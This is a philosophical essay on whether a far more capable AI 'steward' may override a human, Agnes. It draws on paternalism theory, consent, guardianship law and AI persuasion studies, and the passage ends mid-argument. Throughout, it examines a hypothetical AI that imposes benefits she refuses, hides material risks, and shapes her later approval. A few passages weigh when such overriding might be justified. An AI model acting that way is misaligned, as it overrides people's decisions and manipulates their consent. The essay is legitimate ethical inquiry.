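Agnes doesn't know what she is refusing, so a soft paternalist might compare her with the man on the bridge. Soft paternalism allows us to hold the man only until he knows about the danger, and then he decides. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a passage reproduced in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, adds that if the man then condemns what we did, we were still right to stop him once, but would be wrong to do it again. The steward can never fully explain to Agnes what she is turning down, so if her ignorance makes her refusal involuntary, what was meant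 to be a brief permission to intervene would last for the rest of her life.

It seems better to count her refusal as voluntary enough if she knows what she can know: that she won't understand the thing, that the steward thinks highly of it, and whether she could give it back. People often refuse things because they don't understand them, and a man who turns down a complicated investment for that reason isn't making a mistake we need to correct. The bridge case also relies on the fact that we can safely assume the man crossing wants to stay out of the river, while Agnes has no such wish for the nameless good.

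Some philosophers, including Feinberg, require a choice to meet a higher standard when more is at stake. DeMarco argues against such sliding scales in *Competence and Paternalism* (2002). They have an odd effect when the helper is very capable. Refusing an enormous benefit is an enormous loss, so the better the steward's offers became, the harder it would be for Agnes to refuse them validly.

### If the helper really does know better

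Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That was a good argument against interference by other Victorians, but people may not know themselves far better than the steward does.

Feinberg relied instead on personal sovereignty, which he compared to the sovereignty of a nation. A small country keeps its right to govern itself even if its neighbour would run it better. The comparison fits Agnes's case, but it doesn't explain why a person should have this kind of right. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, holds that Feinberg found the best available arguments against hard paternalism. He thinks their failure shows that no case against it succeeds, about as definitively as anything can be shown in moral philosophy. That is a lot to conclude from one writer's arguments, and other philosophers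 have given different accounts of what makes paternalism wrong.

Seana Shiffrin (2000) holds that a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs to decide, because she thinks her judgement is better. This needn't restrict anyone's liberty or even aim at the other person's good. If Agnes asks her sister to post a cheque to the hospice, and her sister sends the money to a charity she thinks more effective, the sister has taken over Agnes's decision, however good the charity is. So on Shiffrin's account, a steward who overrides Agnes wrongs her even if the steward's judgement really is better. But the account covers only what is Agnes's to decide. That clearly includes her body, but the village belongs to everyone who lives there.

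Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism is wrong because it involves a negative judgement about the person it is meant to help. The paternalist tries to benefit someone because he doubts her ability to decide well for herself, even with the relevant information, and so treats her rather like a child. The wrong is harder to see if the doubt is justified. The steward believes that Agnes can't assess the nameless good, and she would agree. Quong can answer that a person's equal standing depends on having the basic ability to form and follow a plan of life, not on how well she uses it. Agnes has that ability, so overruling her because the steward has more of it still treats her as less than an equal.

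The phrase about information raises a further difficulty. It explains why warning someone about a bridge isn't insulting, since the warning implies only that she lacks a fact. The steward could likewise say that it doesn't doubt Agnes's judgement and that she merely lacks information, but she lacks it because her mind can't take it in. Quong's account depends on separating missing information from missing ability, and we can't do that in her case.

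Daniel Groll's 2012 account gives the clearest protection. He distinguishes two ways a helper can consider someone's will. The helper can treat it as one factor, perhaps the weightiest, in what is good for her, or can treat it as settling the matter, without weighing it against her good at all. Groll thinks we owe a competent person the second kind of treatment when the decision is hers.

Suppose the nameless good is worth 100 to Agnes and being overruled by the steward would harm her by 20. A steward that weighs her refusal against the good will overrule her, because she ends up 80 better off. If the good were worth only 15, it would leave her alone. On Groll's view, the steward wrongs her by deciding this way even when it leaves her alone, because it respects her refusal only when overruling her would make her worse off. Greater knowledge would make its figures more accurate, but would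 not entitle it to decide by them.

This protects Agnes only if she is competent, and we need to know why the standard of competence shouldn't rise with her helper's ability. We accept something similar with teenagers. Grill, in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that Feinberg's view can't explain why we may coerce young teenagers for their own good, though they are already fairly autonomous, but may not do the same to adults. The natural explanation is that teenagers are less able than adults, but the steward could also say that all of us are less able than it is.

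### Less able than others, or not able enough

The philosopher Daniel Wikler examined this explanation in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979). The title uses the term then current for people with mild intellectual disabilities. The law often restricted their freedom to marry, sign contracts and manage money for their own protection, and Wikler asked what could justify this. His argument runs roughly as follows.

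1. Suppose that people of average ability may overrule people with mild intellectual disabilities, for their own good, because they are considerably more intelligent and make fewer harmful mistakes.
2. Some people are considerably more intelligent than average, and make fewer harmful mistakes than average people do.
3. So, for the same reason, they may overrule people of average ability.

Few people of average ability accept the conclusion. To avoid it without giving up the restrictions, they need a different justification, and the obvious one is a threshold above which a person can manage her own life. More intelligence might help her manage it better, but wouldn't give her a stronger claim to run it. A familiar example of such a threshold is the eyesight test for drivers. If a driver passes it, a passenger with sharper eyes has no right to take the wheel.

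In the table, ability is a single invented number, which it isn't in real life, and the steward's is far above everyone else's.

| Person | Ability | A lead of 30 points justifies overruling | Anyone above 80 is safe | Anyone above 120 is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with a mild intellectual disability | 70 | Agnes, the physicist and the steward may overrule her | Others may overrule her | Others may overrule her |
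| Agnes | 100 | The physicist and the steward may overrule her | Nobody may | Others may overrule her |
| A brilliant physicist | 130 | The steward may overrule her | Nobody may | Nobody may |

If a lead in capability is enough to justify overruling someone, the steward may overrule every human being, and a newer system with a similar lead over the steward may overrule its judgement about Agnes. Authority over her life would pass to whichever machine was most capable at the time. A reader whose comment appears in *They do not want society to regress to accommodate them* suggests that this has a limit, because rationality presumably has an upper bound. Later generations of minds might think faster without being so much more rational that they could justify overruling earlier ones. That might eventually stop machines from overruling each other, but it would protect humans only if we were already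 near the bound.

With a fixed threshold of 80, Agnes is protected from paternalism no matter how able the steward is. For AI, this is the most important result of Wikler's argument, because it means a gap in ability does not by itself justify paternalism. But the last column shows how she could lose that protection without losing any ability.

### When the world gets harder

Whether someone can manage her life depends partly on how difficult life is, and Wikler argued that society sets much of that difficulty. A person who manages well where work is routine and purchases are simple may not cope with mortgages and insurance contracts. In one of his comparisons, she copes better on a farm than in a city. If the most intelligent people rearranged society to suit themselves, people of average ability might no longer cope. Wikler returned to the problem thirty years later in a chapter on enhanced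 humans. According to Bostrom and Savulescu's *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), he tentatively concluded that in some circumstances a cognitively superior population might have a duty to treat the rest of us paternalistically.

Agnes's village seems to be such a case, since she can no longer plan around her neighbours. But the steward made the village what it is. Someone who rearranges a blind man's furniture can't claim the right to lead him about because he keeps bumping into things. The steward would have a stronger claim if nobody had chosen the change, or if, as it says, nothing else would have saved the village. Even then, Wikler's point makes this partly a question of fairness. A simpler village might have been worse for the other residents, and someone has to decide how much they should give up so that Agnes can cope.

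Support can also lower the demands on a person without making the world simpler. A commenter called Sideways, replying to the passage about farms, wrote that adults with disabilities vote, marry and have careers in a complicated world if they get the help they need. This seems right, especially for AI, because a system that can run a bewildering economy can probably also explain an insurance contract. Before the steward concludes that Agnes can't manage, it should find out whether she can manage with its help. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that competence need not be all or nothing, so she could also fall short in one area without falling short in others. But no amount of support would let her assess the nameless good.

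One could also set the threshold by something other than coping. Agnes can say what she cares about, give reasons, change her mind and answer for her decisions. If these abilities entitle her to run her life, the threshold doesn't rise when the world gets harder to cope with. The steward might claim that its abilities put it above a second threshold, as far above us as we are above animals. It would then have to show that it has a morally important ability we lack, not just more of the ones we have.

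I find... no such protection can be absolute, however.

Suppose life became so dangerous that each decision Agnes made alone carried a one per cent risk of killing her. If she made three a week, her chance of surviving the year would be less than one in four. It would be hard to insist that the steward must only advise her, and Wikler's tentative yes is most persuasive in a world like that.

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) considers a milder gap, in a liberal society where many people refuse safe genetic enhancements because they distrust the evidence, and their descendants fall far behind in health and intelligence. Bognar argues that both groups could keep the same civil and political liberties, and that officials who treated the refusals as a sign of incompetence would be impermissibly paternalistic. But he relies partly on the fact that these people could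 have drawn the right conclusions from the evidence available to them. Agnes can't do that with the nameless good, so his argument protects her less fully.

### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly denies that ordinary competence should protect anyone from interference. Psychologists have found that nearly everyone makes predictable mistakes. *In Defense of Paternalism* (2013) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of drivers thought they were safer and more skilful than the median driver, though at most half of them can be. Conly concludes that governments should sometimes remove bad options, for example by banning cigarettes. She requires that the ban serve people's own long-term ends, that it work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that no other measure be more efficient.

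Conly doesn't think such laws are insulting, because everyone is prone to these mistakes, including the legislators, who can't buy cigarettes either. This is a good reply when people make rules for themselves, but it doesn't carry over to a steward that isn't prone to the same mistakes and doesn't live under its own rules. But the steward could meet her other conditions more easily than a government can. A ban on cigarettes also stops the rare smoker who has thought it through and prefers smoking to a longer life, whereas the steward could leave him alone and stop only the others.

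Conly's argument would give the steward some reason to insist on the injections if Agnes had refused them because she panics at needles, though she badly wanted to use her hands. It gives much less support in the other cases. Agnes and the steward disagree about what her aim for the village was, so the steward can't simply appeal to her aims. The nameless good isn't among her aims unless we count a general wish to live as well as possible, and that wish would justify almost anything.

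An academic paper excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the biases that affect what people buy also affect how they vote, so anyone who restricts shopping because of those biases must either restrict voting too or interfere less with shopping. By this reasoning, if Agnes's biases justify a steward in choosing her meals, they also justify it in filling in her ballot.

### When there is no refusal to overrule

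If Agnes had said nothing instead of refusing, because she can't form a view of the nameless good, the steward would still be acting without her consent. But the accounts of what is wrong with paternalism would no longer apply equally. Groll's objection wouldn't apply, since Agnes has made no decision for the steward to respect. Shiffrin's would be weaker, because the steward isn't replacing a judgement Agnes has made, though it may still be deciding something that is hers to decide. Quong's would still apply if the steward acts because it doubts her ability.

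We often act for people who have no view on the matter, as when a doctor vaccinates a baby. Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism towards children, and on the paternalist when the person is an adult of sound mind. Agnes resembles the baby in having no view of the nameless good, but unlike the baby, she can have a view about receiving things she will never understand. Someone who has never heard of *Tosca* can't have an opinion of it, but she can say that she doesn't want to go out tonight. If Agnes tells the steward not to give her anything it can't explain, she has refused the nameless good, even though she has no idea what it is.

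The steward can rarely claim that the person it serves has no relevant view. If it hasn't asked her, it should. Acting first and relying on her later approval would be risky. Ten warns on The Victorian Web that a helper who can't discover someone's real preferences may end up shaping them to match its own, and she would then approve of what it did.

### Assistants that infer what people need

AI developers already face a small version of this problem. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that tries to work out people's reasons for what they do, including reasons they may not have noticed. For example, a student might have a chatbot do her homework although she wants to learn the subject, and the assistant could respond by setting aside study time in her calendar.

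The researchers had the system observe 12 people's computer use for at least four days and then propose actions. Across 35 tasks, the participants rated the actions based on its inferences as significantly better at meeting their underlying needs, and just as immediately useful. In a separate test, people rated inferences on a scale from −3 to 3. The system's inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method, and 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72. The researchers don't consider the lower accuracy score a real sacrifice, but a helper that acts on its deeper guesses can be wrong about someone in more ways.

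The assistant can propose study time without being paternalistic, since the student can decline, but it would be paternalistic to refuse to do her homework for her own good after she had insisted. She wants both to finish tonight and to learn, so an assistant that calls only one of these her real need is choosing between her aims for her. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AI meant to help people flourish can become paternalistic in this way if it has hidden assumptions about what is good, pushes users towards a narrow set of values and presents the pressure as kindness.

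The 12 participants could at least judge whether a proposed action met a need they recognised. Agnes could do the same if a steward noticed she was lonely. But she couldn't judge whether an action met a need for the nameless good, so if a steward inferred that she had such a need, it would have no rating from her to correct the inference.

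## Consent given beforehand, afterwards or only in hypothesis

Agnes can't judge the nameless good, but she could still agree to it, much as people agree to operations they don't understand. If her agreement counts as consent, the steward would not be acting paternalistically by Dworkin's definition, which covers only acts done without the person's consent. Whether it counts depends on how much she has to understand.

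### What a patient has to grasp

Mrs Montgomery, a diabetic woman in Scotland, faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she believed most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this wasn't in their interests. The baby was severely injured by lack of oxygen. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in Mrs Montgomery's favour.

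Lord Kerr and Lord Reed held that doctors must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Materiality can't be determined by a percentage alone, because a small chance of a stiff finger might be material to a violinist but not to a banker.

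Identifying an operation's risks takes medical skill, but deciding whether to take them also depends on what the patient values. She needs to understand only what bears on that decision, not the surgery itself. The judges added that a doctor can't meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp.

Agnes could therefore consent to the injections without knowing how they work, provided the steward told her what they might do to her and what else she could try. Losing ten years of memory would be a material risk. The steward could also have warned her that the school and the market would go, and that she might not recognise the village afterwards. She could have understood that warning and still said yes. If the steward kept quiet because it expected her to say no, it did what the obstetrician did.

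With the nameless good, the steward can warn Agnes about some ordinary side effects, such as losing touch with her friends. But it can't tell her what she would gain, and the judges wanted patients to understand the expected benefits as well as the risks. They did let a patient decline to hear about the risks, but that patient could still ask for the explanation later. Agnes can't decline an explanation in this way because there is none to give her.

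Strictly, the case concerned negligence, and a patient who was told too little may still have validly agreed to the operation. Agnes's yes might likewise be enough to stop the nameless good from being an assault, but it would be much weaker evidence that she made an informed choice.

### Binding one's later self

In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him however much he begged. An agreement in which someone binds her later self is now called a Ulysses contract. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that if she stops sleeping and starts giving her savings away, her doctors should keep her in hospital and give her a named drug for up to three weeks, even if she refuses at the time.

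The doctors can then rely on her own decision as well as their view of what is good for her. How far they can rely on it depends on the details. She has had earlier episodes, so she knows what she is agreeing to and what her refusal will probably sound like. Other people can check whether the conditions hold, and the treatment has an end. If she had written only "treat me whenever you think I'm unwell", her doctors would be deciding which of her refusals counted.

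Agnes might similarly tell the steward to carry on with the village for five years even if she loses heart and asks it to stop. That would be sensible if she expected to panic in the first bad winter. But the woman with bipolar disorder was guarding against refusals caused by her illness, whereas Agnes may object because she has looked at the village with a sound mind and concluded that the steward has failed. If her contract overrides that objection too, she loses the one she most needs. Unlike many people who wrote directives before developing dementia, she can still consider her earlier reasons and reject them, so it is harder to see why the earlier decision should take precedence.

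### Agreeing to whatever comes

Agnes could go further and tell the steward to do whatever it thinks best, including things she will never understand. It isn't obvious that this is consent. People do consent to things they can't foresee in detail. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) gives the example of a boxer who, by stepping into the ring, makes it permissible for his opponent to punch him. The boxer doesn't know which punches will land, but he knows what a punch is and that the bell will end the round.

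Enoch also mentions someone who accepts an arbitrator's authority. She has perhaps given the arbitrator the power to create duties for her, though she hasn't agreed to any particular ruling. This seems a better description of what Agnes has done. She has given the steward the power to decide about the nameless good, without consenting to the good itself.

To say what power Agnes has given, we need to know its limits. An arbitrator who settles a dispute over a fence has no say in whom the neighbours marry. If Agnes rules out changes to her memory and anything irreversible, the steward can exceed its authority, and somebody may be able to tell when it does. If her permission covers everything, it is hard to distinguish from giving up the decision. A person can reasonably do that for a weekend, by booking a mystery tour. Doing it for the rest of her life is harder to justify, particularly if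 she can't change her mind.

### The right to take it back

The usual safeguard for broad consent is that the person can withdraw it. How much this protects her depends on whether she can tell when something has gone wrong. Suppose a hundred people are in Agnes's position, and the steward succeeds with 90 and fails with 10. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Revoke after a failure | Revoke after a success |
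|---|---|---|
| The cure | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 |
| The village | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 |
| The nameless good | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |

People who have had the cure revoke almost only when it has gone wrong. With the village, 80 people revoke, because the place looks wrong to them whether or not the steward succeeded. The steward had succeeded for 72 of them, or 90 per cent, which is the same as the overall success rate, so revoking is no evidence of failure. Nobody revokes the nameless good, because failure looks the same to them as success, so the right to revoke protects them from none of the ten failures.

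An honest steward would tell Agnes if it learned that she had reason to revoke her consent, but it couldn't tell her about mistakes it hadn't noticed. She could also make her consent lapse every few years, and live without the steward's help for a while before deciding whether to renew it. This would work for anything whose absence she could notice, but it wouldn't bring back lost memories or a school whose families had moved away.

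The right to revoke still has some value when Agnes can't use it to catch mistakes. She may revoke because she is tired of the arrangement, and she doesn't owe the steward a better reason. The right then protects her final say, though it does little to protect her from harm.

### Coming to welcome it later

Parents who make a child go to school don't wait for the child's consent. Gerald Dworkin suggested that they are betting the child will later recognise the wisdom of what they did, which he called future-oriented consent. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea beyond children. On her account, the basis for justifying paternalism is actual consent, which can come after the act as well as before. It can be enough that the person is disposed to consent when someone asks her or tells her a relevant fact. The steward might hope to justify giving Agnes the nameless good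 in this way, if it could be confident that she would later consent.

But being glad about something isn't the same as consenting to it. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009), a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and it turns out a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. The owner can be glad of the prank and still demand compensation for the bag. Chwang therefore takes consent, whether before or after an act, to involve not minding the act, meaning that one gives up any claim to compensation. By this standard, Agnes could enjoy the nameless good without having consented to it.

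Critics also object that lightning might strike the person before she approves, so whether the act was right would depend on luck. Chwang replies that prior consent has the same weakness, because someone could trick a surgeon into believing a patient had agreed. If we judge the surgeon by what she could reasonably expect, we should judge people who rely on later consent the same way. This is a good reply, and luck would matter less for a steward that could predict Agnes's reactions than for any parent.

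But the act can itself produce the approval, and this objection becomes more serious the better the steward is at predicting and shaping Agnes's reactions. If the nameless good changes what she cares about, she may welcome it however bad it is by her present standards. Chwang generally answers objections by arguing that they apply equally to prior consent, and someone could indeed brainwash a person into agreeing beforehand. But only later approval can result from the act itself, because it always comes from someone the act may already have changed.

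We can't ignore all approval of this kind, because children come to value reading through being taught to read. It seems better to ask whether the person would have disapproved if the result had been bad. Adults who learned the piano as children can compare what they gained with what they missed, and some resent the lessons. But if the steward could have led Agnes to approve of any result, her approval is no evidence that this one was good.

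### How easily AI changes minds

Today's chatbots give some idea of how easily a steward might produce approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, messaged with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

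The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

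Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. After about four and a half months, they found no difference in how much people chose to give, whether they had talked to the AI or to canvassers.

Covert persuasion changed opinions much less than open persuasion in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on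 a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is reassuring about secret nudging by chatbots, though the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Agnes is less protected, because she wants to know whether her village is alive and will keep asking. She would start the kind of conversation that moved people most, and she could have it again whenever the effect wore off. The steward also arranges much of her life, which no chatbot in these experiments did.

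People's trust in an AI doesn't show that it has helped them either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for it reported more trust in AI afterwards than those who heard the case against it. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far less able to promote conspiracies, so the steward's honesty gives Agnes some protection.

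Honesty may not be enough, though. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. The steward could be truthful about the nameless good and still give Agnes no reasons she could inspect. If she came to approve of it, she would be trusting the steward, as she did before.

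### What she would have agreed to

The steward might say instead that Agnes would consent if she understood. Doctors reason in a similar way when they give a blood transfusion to an unconscious stranger. But it is puzzling that this should justify anything. As Enoch points out, if you are thirsty, it is no help that there would have been water in other circumstances. There is also an argument that hypothetical consent does no work even when it seems to:

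1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because, for example, she wants to go on living.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to go on living, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch accepts that the permission may ultimately rest on the patient's reasons, but denies that her hypothetical consent therefore makes no difference. She might have feared death, trusted doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, but she would have consented in each case, and the doctor doesn't need to know which reason she had.

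He then compares patients who need a transfusion. Some are Christian Scientists whose faith forbids it, and others would refuse only because they fear needles and would gladly lose that fear. The table applies his distinction between having the final say and living by values one accepts.

| Patient | Does a transfusion override her decision? | Does it violate her deep commitments? |
|---|---|---|
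| Awake, refuses from fear of needles | Yes | No |
| Awake, refuses on religious grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious, would refuse from fear of needles | No, she hasn't made one | No |
| Unconscious, would refuse on religious grounds | No, she hasn't made one | Yes |

Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the unconscious patient who fears needles. He isn't sure whether the doctor may treat the unconscious Christian Scientist, but he is sure that treating her is more troubling, even if she would be happy about it afterwards. Hypothetical consent can therefore help us respect people's values if we ask what they would agree to based on commitments they really have.

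Hypothetical consent can't replace having the final say. Enoch imagines asking his daughter for the salt at dinner, and she refuses to pass it because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but the decision is his, even if he might have decided otherwise in other conditions. Similarly, he thinks a dictatorship that suited everyone's deepest commitments would still deny them the final say.

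If Agnes had been unconscious when the steward discovered the injections, it could have given them to her on the grounds that she would have agreed. The steward can't defend the village this way, because Agnes is awake and objects to it, and because they disagree about which of her commitments the village was supposed to meet. Agnes-Plus might consent to the nameless good, but not on the basis of commitments that Agnes has. The steward would do better to look at how Agnes has lived. If she has always welcomed the unfamiliar, or always refused gifts she couldn't return, that commitment is her own and would be some guide to what she would want while she was unconscious. Once she woke up, the steward could ask her.

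## How guardianship law decides for people who cannot

Some patients can never be asked what they want, because they stay unconscious or wake up unable to follow the question. Somebody still has to make decisions about their surgery and pay their rent. Guardianship law governs who may decide for them, and how. Traditionally a guardian decides for a ward, though in England the court now appoints a deputy. The law has dealt with this problem for centuries, so it is the obvious model for a steward acting for people who can't understand its actions.

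### Who counts as unable to decide

In England and Wales, the main statute is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision, and under the Act a person has it unless someone shows on the balance of probabilities that she doesn't. That means showing that she can't do at least one of these things:

1. understand the information relevant to the decision, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not at all,
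2. retain the information, if only for a short time,
3. use or weigh it in reaching a decision, or
4. communicate the decision, by talking, signing or any other means.

Her inability to decide must also be caused by an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the test of the four abilities "functional" because it concerns how someone decides.

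Someone can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. A man with early dementia may be able to choose his lunch and his visitors but not to sell his house, though on a good morning he may be able to do that too. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed. If he can follow an explanation of the decision in simple words or pictures, he understands it well enough.

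Agnes passes this test for the injections, and could have passed it for the village if the steward had warned her. She arguably can't understand the information that matters most about the nameless good, but she would still have capacity in English law because nothing is wrong with her mind or brain. If she refused, nobody could use the Act to overrule her.

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 uses much the same functional test as English law but doesn't require an impairment. Many reformers prefer this because the English requirement singles out people with disabilities, and the Irish test is probably fairer to them. But if the world became too complex for anyone to understand, Agnes would count as incapable without the impairment requirement.

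### Asking what the person would have chosen

Under the standard of substituted judgement, whoever decides for a person who lacks capacity asks what that person would have decided if able. *Tipping the Scales* (1999), an article on the doctrine in Massachusetts, revisits the old legal distinction between lunacy, which meant losing one's reason, and idiocy, which meant never having had it. Substituted judgement suits people who have lost their reason, because they usually leave some evidence of what they would want.

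Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in 1975, and she never regained awareness. Her father asked a court to make him her guardian so that he could have her ventilator switched off. New Jersey's supreme court reasoned in 1976 that if she became lucid for a moment and understood her condition, she could refuse the ventilator, and that she shouldn't lose this right because she was unconscious. The judges gave little weight to remarks she had made to friends about such cases. They let her father and family judge what she would choose, provided her doctors and a hospital ethics committee saw no reasonable possibility of recovery. Doctors weaned her off the ventilator, and she breathed on her own until she died in 1985.

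The evidence was better in a case before the Massachusetts Appeals Court (1979). A man with irreversible dementia had lost all kidney function, and his wife and son believed that he would want to stop dialysis even though he would then die. The trial judge found that he would. In *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), the state's highest court gave great weight to what a ward had wanted while competent, unless on reflection he would choose differently in his changed circumstances. Agnes's steward could use this exception to set aside almost any wish she once expressed, by arguing that the wish no longer applies because nearly everything around her has changed.

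The standard becomes stranger if the person has never been competent. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had lived in state institutions for about fifty years, and had a mental age of under three. In 1976 doctors found that he had leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 per cent chance of remission, probably for two to thirteen months, and would make him very sick. Most competent patients accepted it. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, Justice Liacos (1977) held that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, taking into account that he was not and never would be.

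Read literally, this is close to a contradiction, but it reflects a real difference between Saikewicz and other patients, who put up with the needles and the nausea because they know what they are for. He would have known only that strangers were holding him down and hurting him. The court approved withholding the treatment, and he had died by the time Liacos published the reasons. One may doubt that the decision was his own in any sense. Saikewicz had left no values for the court to apply, so it is hard to see how asking what he would choose differed from asking what would be best for him.

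Railton's question has a similar form, since Agnes-Plus must say what she would want if she were going to live as Agnes. Saikewicz's case also illustrates how the burdens of a benefit can be worse for someone who can't see the point of it. If the nameless good involved pain, or took her away from her friends, Agnes would have to bear this without knowing why. Her steward would have to count that against the good, however valuable it was.

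Liacos also held that such decisions belonged in court, and some doctors resented it. In 1978 the physician Arnold Relman complained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about judges acting as physicians. *Medical Decisionmaking for Incompetent Persons* (1987) answers that this view is too narrow, because courts and doctors have different roles. A superhuman steward could make Relman's complaint about any person who reviewed its work, and the answer would be partly the same. A judge can ask what a treatment will be like for this patient without knowing more medicine than the doctors, but she does need to be able to follow their evidence.

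### Best interests from the patient's point of view

English law instead uses the best interests standard, under which decisions are based on what would be best for the person. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define "best interests" because it covers such varied decisions, according to the official notes on section 4. That section lists steps the decision-maker must take. He must consider whether and when the person will regain capacity, and involve her as fully as practicable. He must also consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her if she had capacity. Where practicable and appropriate, he must consult those who care for her. If he does all this and reasonably believes his decision is best for her, he has complied, even if he turns out to be wrong.

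The leading case concerned David James, a professional musician for more than fifty years. In 2012 he was in critical care, dependent on a ventilator, after a series of infections, a stroke and a cardiac arrest. He could no longer decide about his treatment, but he kissed his wife when she leaned over him and smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper. The hospital sought a declaration that it could withhold three treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. An independent specialist at first thought that even his current treatment should stop, because he would never work as a musician again. The trial judge refused the declaration. Two weeks later, when James had deteriorated badly, the Court of Appeal granted it. He died on 31 December.

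Lady Hale (2013), in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, held that anyone applying the best-interests test should try to see the decision as the patient himself would, rather than ask what a reasonable patient would want. Treatment could be worthwhile if it let James resume a life he would regard as worthwhile, even if he didn't return to good health. His wishes were part of working out what was right for him, but they didn't have to prevail, because even a fully capable patient can't always have what he wants. As a simple example, Hale said that it can't be in a patient's best interests to get food he dislikes if other, equally nutritious food is available. She thought that the Court of Appeal had stated the law wrongly but had reached the right result, given how much worse James had become.

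The trial judge in that case, Peter Jackson, later faced a patient who could object. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, Jackson (2015) had to decide whether surgeons could amputate a 73-year-old man's infected foot against his will. Mr B would die without the operation, perhaps within days, but might live for about three years if he had it. He had a long-standing mental illness and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He believed his leg would recover if he were allowed to use it, and he cut off any discussion of the options. Jackson found that Mr B couldn't weigh the medical evidence and so lacked capacity.

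The hospital argued that Mr B's wishes should carry very little weight because they were so closely connected with the illness that had taken away his capacity. Jackson rejected any automatic discount. Only a capable patient's refusal settles the matter, but there is no theoretical limit to how much weight an incapable patient's refusal can have. He wrote that losing capacity isn't an "off-switch" for a person's rights, and that thinking of Mr B without his illness and his beliefs made no more sense than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart".

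Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked with him for over an hour. Mr B said he wasn't afraid of dying and didn't want the operation even if he was going to die. The psychiatrist favoured surgery by a very fine margin, then said in evidence that he didn't really know where the balance lay. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, also came down narrowly in favour. Jackson refused permission, writing that "there is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them." Staff would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, he would never have lived in his own home again, and he would have believed that the surgeons had defied God.

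Mr B's objection therefore weighed heavily although he was wrong about his leg. Agnes's objection to the village should weigh at least as much, since she is well and may not be wrong. The steward can't dismiss it by showing that she has missed something. But Jackson could imagine, fairly accurately, what amputation would mean to a fiercely independent man, and it is much harder to imagine what the nameless good would mean to Agnes. She has a point of view on the side effects and on accepting things she can't understand, but not on the benefit.

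### Will and preferences

Mr B got his way, but only because a judge agreed that he should. For some disability-rights lawyers, that is the trouble with best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires states to provide the support they need to exercise it. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should abolish guardianship and replace it with supported decision-making. The committee's argument runs roughly like this:

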